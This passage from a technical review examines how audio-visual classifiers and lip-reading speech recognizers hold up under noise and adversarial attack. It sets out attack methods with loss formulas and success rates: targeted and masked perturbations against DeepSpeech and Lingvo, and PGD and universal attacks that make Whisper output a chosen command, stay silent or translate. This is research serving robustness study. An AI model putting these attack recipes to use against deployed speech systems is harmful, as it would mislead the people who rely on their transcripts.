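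Yu and colleagues say, however, that the oversized vectors appear only when the perturbation is confined to a small area. An attacker who perturbs a whole sound track can shift many features moderately, all in the harmful direction, and may never produce an unusually large one. So the patch experiments support the claim that one very large vector can dominate an average, but they don't show that features from attacked sound are usually abnormal in size. If those features are usually normal in size, a cap set just outside the normal range would give little protection.

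### Why joint training leaves a model leaning on one stream

How far one stream can move the total also depends on training. Designers usually train both encoders and the last layer together, with one loss for the fused output. For the two-answer model, a common choice is $\mathcal{L} = \log(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s = s_a + s_v$ is the fused score and positive is correct. Its gradient is the same for both streams:

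$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_a} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_v} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{s}}.$$

This has a size of 0.5 when $s$ is 0 and about 0.007 when $s$ is 5. If the sound is easier to learn from and soon brings the total to 5 by itself, the image encoder gets roughly a seventy-fifth of the correction it got from that clip at the start. The fused answer is already right, so training does little to improve the image features, however useful they might be on their own.

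In *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) study how this imbalance, known from earlier research on joint training, affects robustness. They trained a network with one ResNet18 for sound and one for images on a 31-class version of Kinetics-Sounds. It was 64.3% accurate with both streams but only 23.0% accurate without the sound. A training procedure designed to balance the streams raised accuracy without the sound to 59.1%, so the images themselves weren't the cause of the low accuracy.

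Their model relied on sound, whereas Li and colleagues' model for the same collection of clips relied on video. The clips alone therefore do not determine which stream a model relies on, and the choice of network, input features and training must matter too.

Kim and Ghosh point out another source of imbalance, which doesn't depend on how fast each stream learns. Suppose the correct score is $z_1 + z_2 + 10z_3$, where $z_1$ is information found only in the sound, $z_2$ only in the image, and $z_3$ in both. A model can take $z_3$ almost entirely from the sound, with a weight of 9 on the sound and 1 on the image, or evenly, with 5 on each. Both versions are perfect on clean data, so that accuracy is no reason to prefer the even split.

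With the lopsided split, a sign attack on the sound moves the score by $(1 + 9)\epsilon = 10\epsilon$, while one on the image moves it by only $2\epsilon$. With the even split, either attack moves it by $6\epsilon$. Kim and Ghosh prove that in a case like this no division of the shared weight can bring the larger multiple of $\epsilon$ below half the total weight, which is 6 here. Balancing the streams reduces the worst-case damage but doesn't limit it to a fixed amount, because the score still moves in proportion to $\epsilon$. A linear model doesn't have to split the weight unevenly, and the standard least-squares solution happens to give the even split.

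### A missing stream and a hostile one

Engineers have often tested fused models by blurring one input, adding noise to it or removing it. According to Yang, Lin and colleagues, experiments on robustness with several streams had covered only such corruptions before their own work on attacks. In the linear example it is easy to see how far apart these tests are:

| Condition of the sound | Sound score | Fused score |
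|---|---|---|
| Clean | +2 | +5 |
| Random noise, each sample moved up or down by 0.001 | about +1.9 to +2.1 | about +4.9 to +5.1 |
| Missing, so that it contributes nothing | 0 | +3 |
| Under attack, epsilon 0.001 | −6 | −3 |

An attacked stream can add evidence for a wrong answer as well as remove evidence for the right one, while a missing stream only does the latter. So if a model works well with the sound switched off, its image half is competent, but the model may still give the wrong answer when the sound is attacked.

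Removal isn't always milder than an attack. In the example, the attack does more damage than removal only when it pushes the sound score below zero, which again takes an epsilon above 0.00025. A weaker attack leaves some helpful evidence in place. Yang, Wei and colleagues found both cases in the jointly trained network. Removing the sound cut its accuracy to 23.0%, and attacking the sound with PGD, at an L2 budget of 1.0, cut it further, to 11.0%. But removing the images left accuracy at 48.0%, while attacking them with the same budget left it at 61.6%. That attack was apparently too weak to cancel the help the images gave. A larger budget might have reversed the order.

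Completely removing a stream's influence is also harder in a deep network than in the example. An encoder that receives silence or a black frame still produces features, and the last layer may treat them as evidence for a particular event.

### The margin analysis

Yang, Wei and colleagues turn the argument about weights into a formula for how large a perturbation must be to change the model's prediction. Their model uses concatenation and a linear last layer, so each class's score is a sound part plus an image part plus a constant. Let $y$ be the correct class and $j$ its closest rival. The model stays correct as long as $y$'s score is higher than $j$'s, so the perturbation must be large enough to reduce that lead to zero.

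The last layer has a list of sound weights for each class, $W_y^a$ and $W_j^a$. The sound margin is

$$\zeta_a = \frac{(W_y^a - W_j^a)\cdot g_a(x_a)}{\lVert W_y^a - W_j^a \rVert_2},$$

where $g_a(x_a)$ is the sound's feature vector. It measures how far that vector lies from the boundary at which the sound favors neither class. A positive margin means that the sound favors the correct class, and a negative one that it favors the rival. The image margin $\zeta_v$ has the same definition with image weights and features.

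The integration factor $c_a = \lVert W_y^a - W_j^a \rVert_2$ measures how strongly a change in the sound margin affects the decision, and $c_v$ does the same for the image. With $\beta$ for the difference between the two classes' constants, the lead of the correct class is

$$c_a\zeta_a + c_v\zeta_v + \beta.$$

The remaining quantity describes the encoder. The Lipschitz constant $\tau_a$ is the fastest rate at which the sound margin can change as the sound input changes. If the attacker alters the sound by an amount $r$, measured in the L2 norm, the margin moves by at most $\tau_a r$, and the lead falls by at most $c_a\tau_a r$. To erase the lead, the perturbation $\delta_a$ therefore has to satisfy

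$$\lVert \delta_a \rVert_2 \;\ge\; \frac{c_a\zeta_a + c_v\zeta_v + \beta}{c_a\tau_a}.$$

Yang, Wei and colleagues call the denominator the vulnerability indicator, $\eta_a = c_a\tau_a$. For an attack on the image, the numerator is the same and the denominator is $\eta_v = c_v\tau_v$. For an attack on both streams, the denominator is $\sqrt{\eta_a^2 + \eta_v^2}$.

The linear example fits the formula exactly. If every audio weight has an absolute value of 0.5, $\eta_a$ is $0.5 \times \sqrt{16{,}000}$, or about 63.2, and the lead is 5, so the attacker needs a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.079. Moving each of the 16,000 samples by 0.000625, the threshold found earlier, gives the same size. The clean image appears only in the numerator, so it can increase the perturbation needed to attack the sound, but it does not reduce $\eta_a$.

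Modality preference affects both parts of the fraction. The neglected stream develops a small margin, which lowers the numerator for every attack. The preferred stream gets a large integration factor, which raises the denominator when the attacker targets it. If its encoder is also sensitive, with a high $\tau$, the two effects multiply. For example, with a lead of 5, $\eta_a = 60$ and $\eta_v = 10$ (invented figures), the bound is 0.083 for an attack on the sound and 0.5 for one on the image. For an attack on both, it is 0.082, hardly lower than for the sound alone. This would explain why attacking one particular stream can be almost as effective as attacking both. Yang, Wei and colleagues estimated the indicators for their jointly trained network and found that the sound was the more vulnerable stream.

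### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a lower bound, so perturbations smaller than the bound must fail, but larger ones may fail too. A stream with a lower bound of 0.083 may withstand perturbations up to 0.6, while one with a bound of 0.5 fails at 0.51. Yang, Wei and colleagues use the difference between the bounds to explain why attacks on the sound work better. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the measured accuracies, but the bounds alone don't establish it. They also note that Lipschitz constants take a lot of computation to find for a deep network.

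Comparing $\eta_a$ with $\eta_v$ also depends on the units used for each stream. If an engineer stores the same sound as numbers ten times larger and adjusts the encoder to match, $\tau_a$ becomes ten times smaller and the sound looks ten times less vulnerable, although the model behaves as before. The comparison is meaningful only if equal L2 changes to sound and image are equally easy to make or equally hard to notice, and the analysis gives no reason to think they are.

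The formula also doesn't account for a cap. Capping the sound score can make an attack on the sound impossible however large the perturbation, as in the example, but the score still changes just as fast until it reaches the cap, so the bound stays finite. A designer can use the analysis to make a successful attack require a larger perturbation, but not to limit the damage. The analysis also doesn't compare the fused model with the clean stream alone, because it considers only clips that the fused model gets right and measures how far they are from an error.

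Perhaps the most important assumption is that the streams stay separate until the last layer, but in many models they interact earlier. Sound may rescale the image features, as in FiLM, or direct attention within the frame, as in Tian and Xu's localization model. Yang, Wei and colleagues extend their bound to these models by letting each margin depend on both inputs. The denominator for an attack on the sound then becomes $c_a\tau_{aa} + c_v\tau_{va}$, where $\tau_{aa}$ and $\tau_{va}$ are the sensitivities of the sound margin and the image margin to the sound. The second term accounts for the damage a perturbed sound can do to the evidence the model takes from an untouched image.

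Zhang and colleagues designed one of their two-stream attacks to make sound and image disagree. When the streams interact early, capping the sound's score is no longer enough, because a perturbation in the sound has already changed the image features by the time the model adds up the scores.

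## How much does lip reading help speech recognition in ordinary noise?

Speech recognition offers the best evidence that a second stream can help. Background noise affects only the sound, as an attack on the sound does. We can therefore compare a recognizer that uses both sound and lips with the same two baselines, one that uses only the noisy sound and one that uses only the lips.

### From mouth and sound to text

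The usual reference model is AV-HuBERT, which Shi, Hsu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction*. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025), who built on it in *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation*, describe its inputs. The video input is a square of 96 by 96 pixels around the mouth, cropped from each frame at 25 frames per second. For the sound, the software measures the energy in 26 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. It groups four measurements together to match each 40-millisecond video frame, which gives 104 numbers per frame.

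An image network turns each mouth crop into a feature vector, and a single linear layer does the same for the sound. The model then concatenates the two vectors, an approach called middle fusion. A transformer relates each frame to the rest of the clip, and a decoder writes the transcript piece by piece.

Sound is much easier to transcribe than lip movement, so joint training tends to produce a model that neglects the lips. Shi, Hsu and colleagues counter this with modality dropout, which sometimes replaces all of one stream's features with zeros during the first stage of training. With $f_t^a$ and $f_t^v$ for the sound and video features of frame $t$, the transformer receives

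$$f_t = \begin{cases} [f_t^a;\, f_t^v] & \text{with probability } p_m \\ [f_t^a;\, 0] & \text{with probability } (1-p_m)\,p_a \\ [0;\, f_t^v] & \text{with probability } (1-p_m)(1-p_a). \end{cases}$$

This stage needs no transcripts. The model predicts what kind of speech sound belongs in stretches that the training procedure has hidden. It trains on transcribed clips only afterwards.

### What the lips leave out

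"Pat", "bat" and "mat" look alike on a speaker's lips, which close and then open for all three. The consonants differ in what the vocal cords and nose do, which is out of sight. Shi, Hsu and colleagues list "f" and "v", and "sh" and "ch", as other pairs that a single image can't separate. A recognizer can still use context to help guess the word, since a cat is more likely to sit on a mat than on a bat.

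Researchers measure the result by word error rate. With $S$ substituted words, $D$ deleted words, $I$ inserted words and $N$ words actually spoken, it is

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

which can exceed 100% if the model inserts many words. Jain and Harte (2026), in *AVSRBench*, give examples from a collection of spoken commands. For "place blue in b 7 please", AV-HuBERT produced "place blew and be 7 please" from the sound and "but it's blue and pizzaval bees" from the lips. The first has three errors in six words, or 50%, and two of them sound exactly like the right word. The second has an error rate of 100%.

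Lip reading is more accurate on LRS3, a standard collection of TED and TEDx talks with about 433 hours of training video. AV-HuBERT's error rate there from the lips alone is 28.6%, which falls to 26.9% with additional training on automatic transcripts.

### Sound, lips and both in noise

Shi, Hsu and Mohamed (2022), in *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, trained one version of AV-HuBERT on sound alone and another on both streams, and added noise to the LRS3 test clips. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, speech and noise are equally strong, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Babble is a mixture of many voices. The figures are word error rates in percent:

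| Noise | Input | −10 dB | −5 dB | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babble | Sound only | 97.5 | 62.3 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Babble | Both | 34.9 | 16.6 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| One competing speaker | Sound only | 81.7 | 56.2 | 37.3 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| One competing speaker | Both | 11.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Music and natural sounds | Sound only | 38.7 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
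| Music and natural sounds | Both | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Without added noise, the error rate is 1.6% with sound only and 1.4% with sound and lips, so the lips add almost nothing until the sound gets worse. They help most when someone else is talking at the same time. With two equally loud voices, the sound-only model has no cue for which one to transcribe and gets 37.3% of the words wrong. The fused model gets 2.9% wrong, far better than sound or lips alone, probably because even a rough match with the lips is enough to pick out the right voice.

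The fused model beats the sound-only model in every column. It also beats lips alone, which have an error rate of 28.6%, everywhere except in babble at −10 dB, where the fused model's error rate is 34.9%. So adding sound to lip reading can hurt when the noise is very loud, even without an attacker. The harm is small and depends on the recordings. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 28.4% for the same model with a different set of babble, about the same as lips alone.

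### Recent systems and ordinary conversation

The best current systems make very few errors on clean LRS3 clips. The first three rows are Jain and Harte's measurements. The last row is from *Adapting Speech Foundation Models for Unified Multimodal Speech Recognition* by Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025), who connected a pretrained speech model to a large language model.

| System | Lips only | Sound only | Both |
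|---|---|---|---|
| AV-HuBERT | 28.69% | 1.95% | 1.47% |
| Auto-AVSR | 19.10% | 1.00% | 0.90% |
| Llama-AVSR | 26.20% | 0.74% | 0.79% |
| UASR-LLM | 20.9% | 0.84% | 0.69% |

The LRS3 test set lasts less than an hour, so a difference of 0.1 points is perhaps ten words. In babble at 0 dB, *M2S-AVSR* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.00% using both sound and video, compared with 5.80% for AV-HuBERT, but warns that the two tests may have used babble made in different ways. The newer system's error rate may also be lower because it handles noisy sound better, rather than because it gets more help from the lips.

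TED speakers face the camera and speak clearly. In *Candor-LR*, Jain, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained AV-HuBERT on calls and broadcast speech with added babble, then tested it on 60 hours of two-person video calls. At 0 dB, its error rate was 77.5% with sound alone, 69.5% with lips alone and 27.6% with both. At −10 dB, the error rate with both was 82.0%, again worse than with lips alone.

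These results may exaggerate the benefit of video. At 10 dB, a sound-only model that Jain and colleagues trained without added noise had an error rate of 17.3%, compared with 31.0% for their noise-trained one. The fused model's 12.4% improves on the better sound-only model by 5 points, instead of 19. The reference transcripts also came from another speech recognizer, so some of the output counted as wrong may be correct.

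Adding video can make recognition worse when the sound is clean. On the spoken commands, Jain and Harte found that Auto-AVSR's error rate rose from 12.6% with sound alone to 21.5% with both streams, and Llama-AVSR's from 42.3% to 84.1%. They conclude that current fusion methods rely on the video features regardless of their quality. That is plausible, but they compared models that other teams released, and differences in training may explain part of the gap.

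### When the video is blurred, covered or missing

Kim and colleagues damaged the sound and the video at the same time. They covered the mouth with pictures of objects and added blur or visual noise, and in separate tests they covered it with pictures of hands or pixelated the whole frame. The models were trained on video damaged by objects, blur and visual noise, but not by hands or pixelation.

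Their method, CAV2vec, trains AV-HuBERT further on two tasks. In one, the model sees only damaged video and predicts the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the clean sound. In the other, it hears only noisy sound and predicts the features of the clean video. The model thus learns to use each stream to fill in what is missing from the other. Kim and colleagues then trained CAV2vec and the competing models on transcribed clips with the same kinds of damage.

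The error rates below are averages over four types of noise and five signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 10 dB:

| Damage to the video | AV-HuBERT | CAV2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, blur and visual noise | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| Hands over the mouth | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Pixelated frame | 5.8% | 5.1% |

Another model given an equally long extra training stage without these exercises scored between 6.0% and 6.5%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

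With partly damaged video, even the ordinary AV-HuBERT did about as well as Shi, Hsu and Mohamed's version did with undamaged video, which averaged 5.8%. Their sound-only model averaged 25.8%. Partial damage therefore harms recognition far less than losing the video, perhaps because much of each clip remains readable. In training, the damage covered between 10% and 50% of a clip, so the models had learned to use the remaining frames.

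Clean sound can also hide the loss of useful video. Jain and Harte compared front and side views of the same speakers, who exaggerated their lip movements because they were hearing loud noise through headphones. Using the lips alone, Auto-AVSR's error rate rose from 64.9% with the front view to 92.5% with the side view, but when it also had the sound, the rate rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. A model whose score stays stable when the video is damaged may therefore just be relying on the sound.

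### What noisy training teaches

A recognizer largely has to learn to use the lips in noise. Shi, Hsu and Mohamed mixed noise at 0 dB into a quarter of their training clips, both before and after the model began learning from transcripts. Hu and colleagues report that, with a competing speaker at −10 dB, a fused AV-HuBERT trained only on clean sound has an error rate of 93.4%, while the noise-trained version has 11.4%. Both versions receive the same clear view of the lips, but this view was seldom necessary when training on clean sound.

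Shi, Hsu and Mohamed also trained a smaller version on 30 hours of transcribed speech. Training with noise reduced its average error rate in noise from 46.3% to 33.3% with sound alone, and from 28.2% to 10.3% with sound and video. The fused model improved more, which suggests that it learned to use lip movements as well as to tolerate noise. Its error rate on clean sound barely changed.

Hu and colleagues show that a model can learn to handle noise without training on noisy sound. Their system learns from clean clips which speech sounds go with which mouth shapes. It then reconstructs clean sound features from the video and uses them alongside the noisy ones. When trained only on clean sound, it has an error rate of 20.4% with a competing speaker at −10 dB, less than a quarter of the ordinary model's rate with the same training.

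Training with noise also helps with some noises that were not in the training data. Kim and colleagues tested AV-HuBERT with such noises, recorded in eight places such as parks, cafés and stations, and its average error rate was about 5%. But training with noise can also make recognition worse. Jain and colleagues trained AV-HuBERT on TED talks and tested it on video calls with babble at 10 dB. Adding babble to the training clips raised its error rate from 39.0% to 69.5%, and they suggest that the model had fitted the training noise too closely. When they trained it on a wider range of speech, adding babble no longer raised the error rate.

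### Random noise and a search for the worst sound

Noise in a café doesn't depend on the recognizer's weights, but an attacker chooses the added sound because of what it does to the output. Training with noise lowers the average loss over sounds $n$ drawn from some collection $P$, while an attacker looks for the largest loss within a budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{n \sim P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_a+n,\,x_v),\,y\big) \qquad \text{against} \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_a+\delta,\,x_v),\,y\big).$$

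Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The average can be low even when the maximum is very high, because the worst sounds may be so rare that training never includes one.

With the linear sound score from the previous section, random noise would do as much damage as an attack with the same epsilon only if its effect on the score landed about 126 standard deviations from the average. That won't happen in any amount of training.

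Noisy training may still give some protection against attacks. If a linear model with weights $w_i$ trains on squared error and each sample has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise adds $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2$ to the average loss. Training therefore favors smaller weights, which also weaken an attack. But the attacker's best shift may still be large enough to change the answer, and deep networks have no such simple formula.

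Training on noisy clips teaches a fused recognizer to rely on the lips when the sound resembles those clips, in which the noise was loud enough to mask speech. An adversarial perturbation can be much quieter, so the model may keep relying on the sound when it should rely on the lips.

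## Can a lip-reading speech recognizer be fooled through sound or video alone?

An attacker can make a sound-only speech recognizer write almost any sentence by adding noise much quieter than the speech. Few studies have tested whether a view of the speaker's lips would prevent this. The closest evidence comes from Ma, Petridis and Pantic, who attacked two audio-visual recognizers but always perturbed the sound and the video together.

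### How an attacker picks the transcript

In a targeted attack on transcription, the attacker chooses a sentence $y_t$ and searches for a small change to the sound that makes the recognizer write it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_a+\delta),\, y_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Fooling a speech recognizer is harder than fooling an event classifier, because the recognizer has to produce dozens of letters in the right order. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) fooled Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a leading recognizer of the time. DeepSpeech divides each second of sound into 50 frames and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. It then merges repeated symbols and deletes the blanks, so "c c a blank t t" becomes "cat".

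Many different sequences of frames reduce to the same sentence. The probability of the attacker's sentence is the sum over all of them, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{\pi \to y_t}\; \prod_i p_i(\pi_i).$$

Here $\pi$ is a sequence that reduces to $y_t$, and $p_i(\pi_i)$ is the probability of its symbol in frame $i$. Training uses the same loss with the correct sentence in place of the attacker's. The attacker backpropagates through the network and the frequency analysis to get a gradient for every audio sample. To keep the perturbation quiet, Carlini and Wagner started with a loose limit on its loudest sample, tightened the limit whenever the attack worked, and stopped when they could no longer find a perturbation that worked within it.

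They took 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of read speech, and chose ten wrong sentences for each. Every attack made DeepSpeech output the chosen sentence exactly. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 decibels below the speech's peak, or about 3% of its amplitude. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences, or output nothing when someone was speaking. But each attack took about an hour of computing, and they fed the altered files straight to the model without playing them aloud.

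People could often hear these perturbations. In a listening test by Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, 66% of listeners reported noise in clips made by Carlini and Wagner's method, compared with 19% for unaltered clips. Qin and colleagues hid the perturbation with frequency masking, the effect by which a loud sound makes quieter ones at nearby frequencies inaudible. From the original speech, they computed a threshold $\theta(k)$ for each frequency band $k$ and penalized any part of the perturbation whose level $p_\delta(k)$ rose above it:

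$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_a+\delta),\, y_t\big) + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{mean}_k\, \max\big(p_\delta(k) - \theta(k),\, 0\big).$$

They raised $\alpha$ when the attack was working, to make it quieter, and lowered it when the attack failed. Against Lingvo, a newer recognizer from Google, all 1,000 attacks produced the chosen sentence exactly. Lingvo had transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake. The share of listeners who reported noise fell to 23%, too close to the 19% for clean clips to count as a real difference. In a side-by-side comparison, though, listeners still picked the clean clip as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

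The hidden perturbations never worked in simulated rooms, where echoes change the sound before it reaches the recognizer. Qin and colleagues then optimized the perturbation over many simulated rooms at once, which raised the success rate to between 50% and 65% in new simulated rooms. 83% of listeners heard noise at the 50% success rate, and all of them did at 65%. Nobody had yet shown that these attacks would work through a real loudspeaker and microphone. This matters for lip-reading recognizers because an attacker who plays a sound in a room changes only the audio, while someone who uploads an edited video can change both the audio and the video.

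### Where attacks on Whisper stand

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of transcribed speech and copes well with ordinary noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, asked whether it copes equally well with attacks. They ran untargeted PGD on 75 clips of read speech and tried to make Whisper write "OK Google, browse to evil.com" on 17. The results below are for the multilingual versions. All but the last column are word error rates, and the decibel figures are signal-to-noise ratios:

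| Whisper version | No noise | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 40 dB | Target sentence produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 96.1% | 82.3% |
| Base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 90.3% | 80.4% | 76.5% |
| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 61.5% | 52.9% |
| Medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 38.9% | 64.7% |
| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 34.1% | 82.4% |

At 40 dB, the perturbation has one ten-thousandth of the speech's power, yet it does slightly more damage to every version than white noise with the same power as the speech. Larger versions resist the untargeted attack better, but even the largest gets about a third of the words wrong.

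Olivier and Raj also attacked a recognizer that was similar to Whisper Small in size and in accuracy on clean speech but was trained on much less data, all of it audiobook recordings. Under PGD at 40 dB, the two had nearly equal error rates, 63.2% and 61.5%. In white noise, the model trained on less data got 89.1% of the words wrong, compared with 52.0% for Whisper Small. Whisper's training gave it a large advantage in random noise but almost none against this attack. An audio-visual recognizer that does well in babble could have the same weakness.

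The targeted results are harder to interpret. They cover 17 clips, so the difference between 52.9% and 82.4% is five clips. Olivier and Raj also say they counted an attack as successful only if its signal-to-noise ratio was above 30 dB, but their reported averages for the two largest versions are 29.5 and 26.6 dB, so they can't have applied that rule throughout. The targeted attack on Whisper Large evidently needed a louder perturbation than the attacks on the smaller versions.

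Universal perturbations also work on speech recognizers. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) trained one nine-second pattern on 5,000 clips and added it to other clips. They counted a transcript as spoiled if the number of changed letters exceeded half the length of the original transcript. The pattern spoiled 89.06% of DeepSpeech's transcripts and 42.05% of those from WaveNet, a recognizer with a different design.

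Later work has found universal attacks on Whisper with more specific effects. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a sound segment that makes the model end its transcript before writing anything. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports that, for the smaller versions, an attacker can make the segment less audible and keep most of its effect. *Controlling Whisper* (2024) describes another universal attack, which makes the model translate speech when its operator has set it to transcribe.

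Attacks computed on one recognizer have continued to get better at fooling others. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters learned features of the speech and rebuilds the sound from them. Perturbed speech computed on Whisper Small also fooled Whisper Tiny, Whisper Large, and recognizers built on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two networks that learn from untranscribed speech. Such attacks could plausibly transfer to a lip-reading recognizer, since HuBERT is the sound-only predecessor of AV-HuBERT, but that connection doesn't prove they would.

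None of these attacks had to overcome a clean view of the speaker's lips. If an attacker alters the sound of "good morning" so that a sound-only model transcribes it as "call the bank", an audio-visual model still receives video of a mouth saying "good morning". The attack works on that model only if the altered sound is stronger evidence for "call the bank" than the video is for "good morning".

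### Perturbing sound and lips together

Ma, Petridis and Pantic came closest to measuring this. They attacked two audio-visual recognizers to test a detector that checks whether lips and sound match, and tried several limits on how much the attack could change each stream. One recognizer was trained on LRW, a collection of BBC clips in which the model has to name a single word. The other was trained on GRID, in which speakers read six-word commands with a fixed pattern.

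On LRW, they used FGSM to cause any wrong word:

| Sound budget | Video budget | Words recognized correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 16 | 10.40% |
| 256 | 16 | 32.80% |
| 1024 | 4 | 15.20% |

Cutting the sound budget to a quarter raised accuracy by 22.4 percentage points, while cutting the video budget to a quarter raised it by only 4.8. On GRID, they tried to make the recognizer produce an exact sentence of their choice:

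| Sound budget | Video budget | Target sentence produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 8 | 77% |
| 256 | 8 | 8% |
| 1024 | 4 | 66% |

The sound budget fell to a quarter of its original size, and the video budget only to half. But if halving the video budget again had lowered the attack's success rate by another 11 points, the attack would still have succeeded about 55% of the time, compared with 8% after the cut in the sound budget.

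The simplest explanation is that both recognizers relied mainly on sound, so the perturbed sound caused most of the errors. That would fit with how joint training tends to make models rely on the easier stream, which for speech is the sound. It would also suggest that an attacker could cause many of the same errors by perturbing the sound alone.

The figures have other possible explanations, however. Since the video was perturbed in every test, even a small perturbation may have done nearly all the harm that the video could do. If a budget of 4 is enough to make the video strongly favor the wrong word, raising it to 16 would change little, and the video would look unimportant despite its strong effect. When the sound budget was lowered to 256, the LRW model still got two thirds of the words wrong, and we can't tell how many of those errors came from the video.

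The sound and video budgets are also in different units. If the sound samples are 16-bit numbers, which run up to 32,768, a budget of 1024 is about 3% of the maximum. For a recording with a typical level of a tenth of the maximum, FGSM at that budget adds noise only about 10 dB weaker than the speech. At 256, the noise is about 22 dB weaker. Both are much louder than the perturbations that did so much damage to Whisper, which were 35 to 40 dB weaker than the speech, though this isn't quite a fair comparison because FGSM is a weaker attack than PGD. If pixels run from 0 to 255, a video budget of 16 is about 6% of the brightness range. A fourfold cut in the sound budget isn't necessarily equivalent to a fourfold cut in the video budget, so comparing the two can't show that sound is the weaker stream in general.

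FGSM makes the LRW results easier to interpret because its single step starts from the clean clip, so the sound perturbation at a given budget is the same whatever the video budget. In an attack that takes many steps on both streams, each perturbation can adapt to the other. A sound perturbation fitted alongside perturbed lips may be much less effective with clean lips, so removing the video perturbation from a two-stream attack would probably underestimate what an attacker could do with sound alone.

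The attack's success rate on GRID, which fell from 77% to 8% with the smaller sound budget, counts only transcripts that match the attacker's sentence exactly. A transcript that is one word off counts as a failure but may be just as far from what the speaker said as the attacker's sentence is, so the recognizer was not necessarily right on the other 92% of attempts. The smaller budget defeats most attempts to produce a particular command, but it may be enough for an attacker who only wants to spoil a transcript.

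### Attacks on the lips

Lip readers that work without sound are vulnerable too. Researchers have fooled models trained on LRW to recognize single words, and their attack also worked against well-known defenses that transform the video before recognition. *Sub-word Level Lip Reading With Visual Attention* (2021) cites a different attack, on LipNet, an early system that reads whole sentences.

The attack on single words worked better when the researchers aimed it at the model's raw scores instead of its probabilities, probably because probabilities give a confident model's attacker very little gradient. If $z$ is the raw score of the correct word and $p$ is its probability, then

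$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p).$$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. An attack that lowers $z$ directly doesn't have this problem.

Although the mouth is a small part of the picture, AV-HuBERT's mouth crops give an attacker 230,400 pixel values per second to alter, compared with 16,000 audio samples. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' rule for linear models, an attack's effect grows with the number of inputs, but it also depends on the weights, which may be smaller for each pixel. The perturbation also has to stay effective after the software locates the mouth and crops the frame.

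An attack's success against a lip reader shows only how well it works on a model that receives no audio. A recognizer that combines sound and video also receives clean speech, and from clean speech alone AV-HuBERT gets fewer than 2% of the words wrong on TED talks. Altered video would have to override that nearly perfect evidence, which may be difficult but can't be assumed impossible. Even unaltered video made Auto-AVSR worse at transcribing Jain and Harte's spoken commands.

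### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to attack a sound-only recognizer and an audio-visual one under the same limit on adversarial changes to the sound. There also appears to be no published attack through sound or video alone on AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR or Whisper-Flamingo, which adds lip features to Whisper. *DARE* (Mishra, Gupta and Gupta, 2021) also attacks an audio-visual speech recognizer, but attacks on such systems remain rare compared with the many on sound-only ones.

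The experiment would not be hard to set up. *Push-Pull* (2022) already uses single-stream attacks on active speaker detection, the task of finding which person on screen is talking. Shi, Hsu and Mohamed's sound-only and audio-visual AV-HuBERT models would suit a similar test on speech, since both had training in noise. With a lips-only AV-HuBERT alongside them, some of the baselines are already known:

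| Recognizer | Sound under attack | Video under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | To be measured | 1.6% |
| Lips only | 28.6% | To be measured |
| Both | To be measured | To be measured |

These are word error rates on the TED talks in LRS3, and the two known figures are the clean-stream baselines. If an attack on the sound raised the sound-only model's error rate to 90%, a fused model with an error rate of 50% would beat the attacked-stream baseline but not the clean-stream one, and a fused model with a rate of 15% would beat both. The fused model could conceivably beat both at small attack budgets because it does so well in babble, but a quiet attack may be less likely than loud babble to make it rely on the lips.

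Each model would need its own PGD perturbation, computed with the same budget and number of steps. Testing a range of budgets would show whether adding lip video only means the attacker needs a somewhat louder perturbation, or whether it keeps the error rate down even when the perturbation is strong. The sound-only model's perturbation would also be worth trying on the fused model, since an attacker might not know that a camera is present. Random noise at the same budgets would show how much of the effect comes from optimizing the perturbation rather than from adding sound.

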